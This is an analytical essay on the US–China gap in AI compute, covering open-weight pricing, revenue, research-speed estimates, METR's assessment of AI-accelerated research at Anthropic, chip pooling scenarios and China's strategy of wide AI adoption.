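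A developer also loses sales when it releases a model's parameters. On August 26, Zhipu put GLM 5.3 Flash on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, at half price and released the parameters the same day. A day later, 12 other companies were serving the model. By September 15, 26 were, and eight of them charged less than Zhipu. Zhipu's share of the model's traffic on OpenRouter fell from 88% to 22% in 20 days. Total use of the model rose by 17%, but Zhipu's daily traffic fell by 70%. With more chips, Zhipu might have defended its share by offering faster service, but it would still have had to compete on price with companies that had paid nothing to develop the model.

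Revenue matters for the compute gap mainly because it pays for more chips. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) expected compute to lead to more compute in this way, as better models and wider service paid for the next round of research. Rhodium estimates that Chinese companies will invest about $139 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026, against about $800 billion for data centers in the United States. The US figure is nearly six times as large, but the gap in revenue is larger still, because Chinese firms rely more on investors, banks and the state. State-backed funds provided about a quarter of direct investment in Chinese AI in 2026. The spending still strains Chinese firms. The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 to minus 16 billion a year later.

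Compute and revenue also attract researchers. Dan Wang, who writes about China and technology, points out in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that many Chinese researchers move to American companies for the chips as well as the pay.

### From 3.5 times the compute to 1.9 times the speed

AI now does part of AI research, so a developer with more chips can run more AI researchers as well as more experiments. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart. That is well below nine because more companies share the American total. He then accounts for the difficulty of doing research in parallel, since some experiments have to wait for the results of others and teams working at the same time may find the same thing. Assuming equally capable models on both sides, he estimates that the American developer does research about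 1.9 times as fast as the Chinese one.

His figures are close to a square root:

speed ratio = (compute ratio)^p, with p ≈ 0.5.

If p were 0, extra compute would not speed up research at all, and if p were 1, doubling compute would double research speed. The table shows how much the effect of compute depends on p. Of the two larger compute ratios, 5 is close to Pilz and Khan's estimate for OpenAI and ByteDance's Seed, and 10 is their ratio for the top five developers in each country.

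| Compute ratio | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 5.0 |

Only the compute that a developer uses for research speeds up its research. 张 reports an estimate that DeepSeek puts more than 70% of its compute into training. If an American developer with far more customers put half that share into training, its 3.5-fold lead in total compute would shrink to a 1.75-fold lead in research compute, and its research would be only about 1.3 times as fast.

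Human researchers matter too, and China may have more of them. *Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, models AI systems that multiply a company's research talent a thousandfold while its compute stays the same. It finds that progress speeds up only 25-fold because researchers have to wait for chips, and concludes that a Chinese advantage in talent of two to four times would make little difference. That conclusion seems hasty. A 25-fold speedup from a thousandfold increase in talent corresponds to p ≈ 0.47, and at that value a fourfold Chinese lead in talent would make research 1.9 times as fast, enough to cancel the American lead in compute that Parrack describes.

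A harder test is what has happened since 2024. If one side improves its models 1.9 times as fast as the other, the follower's lag grows each month by

(1.9 − 1) / 1.9 ≈ 0.47 months,

or nearly six months a year. American developers had far more compute throughout 2024 and 2025, yet the Chinese lag on the Epoch Capabilities Index fell from 14 months in May 2024 to about five in July 2026. Either compute bought less research speed than the formula suggests, or Chinese developers obtained many of the results without doing the research. The second is easier to believe, given how quickly methods spread and how heavily some Chinese companies appear to have distilled American models.

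Parrack largely accepts this point. He calls the American lead illusory if China can copy secrets, steal parameters or distill the models, and he wants developers to slow down partly to gain time for better security. He reasons that they have room to do so, because a developer with 3.5 times its rival's compute could match the rival's research speed with 29% of its chips and use the rest for customers and safety work. His argument is mainly about the future, when AI may do much more of the research, so the past two years don't refute it.

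### METR's findings at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI speeds up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks at the company, reviewed internal data, interviewed about 15 employees, and measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

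METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. It tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration, so if the pace rose by 90%, AI would account for about 70 percentage points of that rise. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

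The estimate depends heavily on how the benchmarks are analyzed. Other reasonable methods give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons for that lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. The result also applies only to well-specified tasks, where success is easy to check. Outsiders can't judge the rest of the case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

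The study's larger limitation for comparing the US with China is that METR examined one American company and no Chinese ones. Chinese developers also use AI to write code and run experiments, and their models are good enough to help. They may have gained nearly as much as the American company, or much less. METR also didn't measure how the benefit depends on the number of chips, so the study doesn't confirm that 3.5 times the compute makes research 1.9 times as fast.

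If Anthropic kept up its doubled pace and a Chinese follower did not speed up, the follower would fall another half a month behind every month, and a three-month lag would become nine months within a year. But the follower might be able to speed up by copying. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This suggests that a competitor could use some of the methods behind the acceleration, but running large numbers of AI researchers would still take chips. Rhodium Group places self-improving AI at the heart of the current debate in Washington over export controls.

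### What if China pooled its chips?

The national ratio overstates the American advantage if China can put its chips into one project while American companies keep competing. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China starts doing this in 2026. It has 15% of the world's AI compute and gives two thirds of that, or 10% of the world total, to that project. The leading American company has 15% to 20% of the world total, reducing the American lead to between 1.5 and 2 times. However, the scenario assumes almost complete pooling in China and hardly any in the United States.

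Newer figures give about the same result. If the world's stock of AI compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year after the middle of 2026, it reached about 48 million H100-equivalents by early December. China's 10% would be 4.8 million, and the pool, at two thirds of that, would be 3.2 million. OpenAI and Anthropic each have about 4.5 million, or 1.4 times the pool. With the 11-to-1 ratio that Pilz and Khan prefer, China would have about 3.1 million in total, and each American company would have 2.2 times the smaller pool. At p = 0.5, those leads would make American research only 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast as China's.

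Pooling could therefore remove most of the American advantage in research, but two thirds of China's chips would have to stop serving chatbots, shops and video apps, and companies that now compete would have to share their methods. The chips also differ widely in type and are spread across many sites. Huawei's Horinger site, one of the largest in the country, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, so a pool of 3.2 million would fill 40 sites of that size. Separate sites work well for running many experiments at once but much less well for one very large training run. American companies could pool their chips too, and OpenAI and Anthropic together would have nearly three times as much compute as the larger Chinese pool.

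CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* reports that Beijing has been building a national network since 2022, meant to share computing power between regions much as a grid shares electricity. Such a network makes idle chips easier to use, but it doesn't put them under one research team. In December 2026, Pilz and Khan still listed separate Chinese developers, the largest with 875,000 H100-equivalents. The merger that the scenario expected in 2026 has not appeared in public estimates, though China may have a secret project.

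### Is enough compute for one training run enough?

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, makes a related argument that doesn't require pooling compute nationally. It argues that China needs only enough chips for one developer to match the largest American training runs, not as many as the United States has. CSIS compares this to nuclear deterrence, in which a country can be safe with far fewer weapons than its rival. It thought that China already had enough chips to match a cluster of 100,000 chips and could possibly keep up as American clusters grew to 300,000 or 500,000.

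The chip estimates for ByteDance's Seed allow a rough test. If its 875,000 H100-equivalents ran at 35% of their rated 16-bit speed, they would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations a day. Using all of them, Seed could complete

- a run of 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations (the estimate for GPT-5) in two and a half days
- a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations (the estimate for Grok 4) in 19 days
- a run of 4.9 × 10²⁷ operations in about six months.

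The last is a hypothetical run, as large as the largest would be in December 2026 if runs had grown fivefold a year since Grok 4 came out in July 2025. OpenAI's chips could complete it in a little over a month. China has enough compute for the training runs that outsiders know about, which is a good part of the reason its models are only months behind. If runs keep growing, it soon won't have enough.

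CSIS agrees about the longer term. It expects a single leading model to need millions of chips by 2030, and says that relying on a mix of smuggled, downgraded and domestic chips will no longer work then. Its optimism about China's clusters was only partly right. Horinger now has more than 100,000 chips, as many as xAI's first Memphis cluster, but Colossus 2 has about 18 times Horinger's compute.

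The argument also leaves out most of what developers do with their chips. A final training run uses less compute than the experiments that come before it, and developers also need chips to run the finished model for customers. Moonshot had enough chips to train K3 but not enough to sell it to everyone who wanted it.

### Wide use instead of the best model

China's government may not be trying to build the best model. In April, Chan (2026) told a House committee in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if only compute and a race to human-level AI mattered. But he thinks Chinese officials care more about using AI in factories, hospitals and government offices. For much of that work, a cheap model that is some months behind is good enough.

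There are signs that this approach is working. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. In a joint report published in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, though much of this use was hard to track. The committee attributed their spread to low cost, easy customization and near-frontier performance, and found no American open-weight model that could compete on price and quality. Download totals don't settle whether the approach is working, because they don't measure how much work a model does.

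Wide use also takes compute, because the model has to run every time a person or a factory uses it. For Chinese companies serving customers from their own chips, the compute shortage is as much of an obstacle to wide use as it is to research. The shortage matters less outside China. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that the infrastructure behind the American advantage in chips and cloud services also gives Chinese models a way to spread. A Chinese open-weight model can therefore gain users around the world without running on Chinese chips.

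DeepSeek earns little from its models, however. 张 reports an estimate that only about 8% of what customers spend on them goes to the company. The Chinese approach may bring influence and reduce American developers' sales, but it does much less to pay for the next generation of Chinese chips and models. Chan also acknowledges that closed models have made American companies far more successful at earning money directly.

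His argument is stronger for machines. The Chinese company Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and China's suppliers of batteries, motors and sensors give it an advantage in making many more. American companies lead in driverless cars and in some of the models that control robots, but Chan thinks they may struggle to produce robots on the same scale. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, said in August that explosive growth still depended on software breakthroughs (Zhou, 2026, *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*). More compute could help an American company make those breakthroughs first. If the methods then reached China within months, as many others have, Chinese factories could still build most of the robots.
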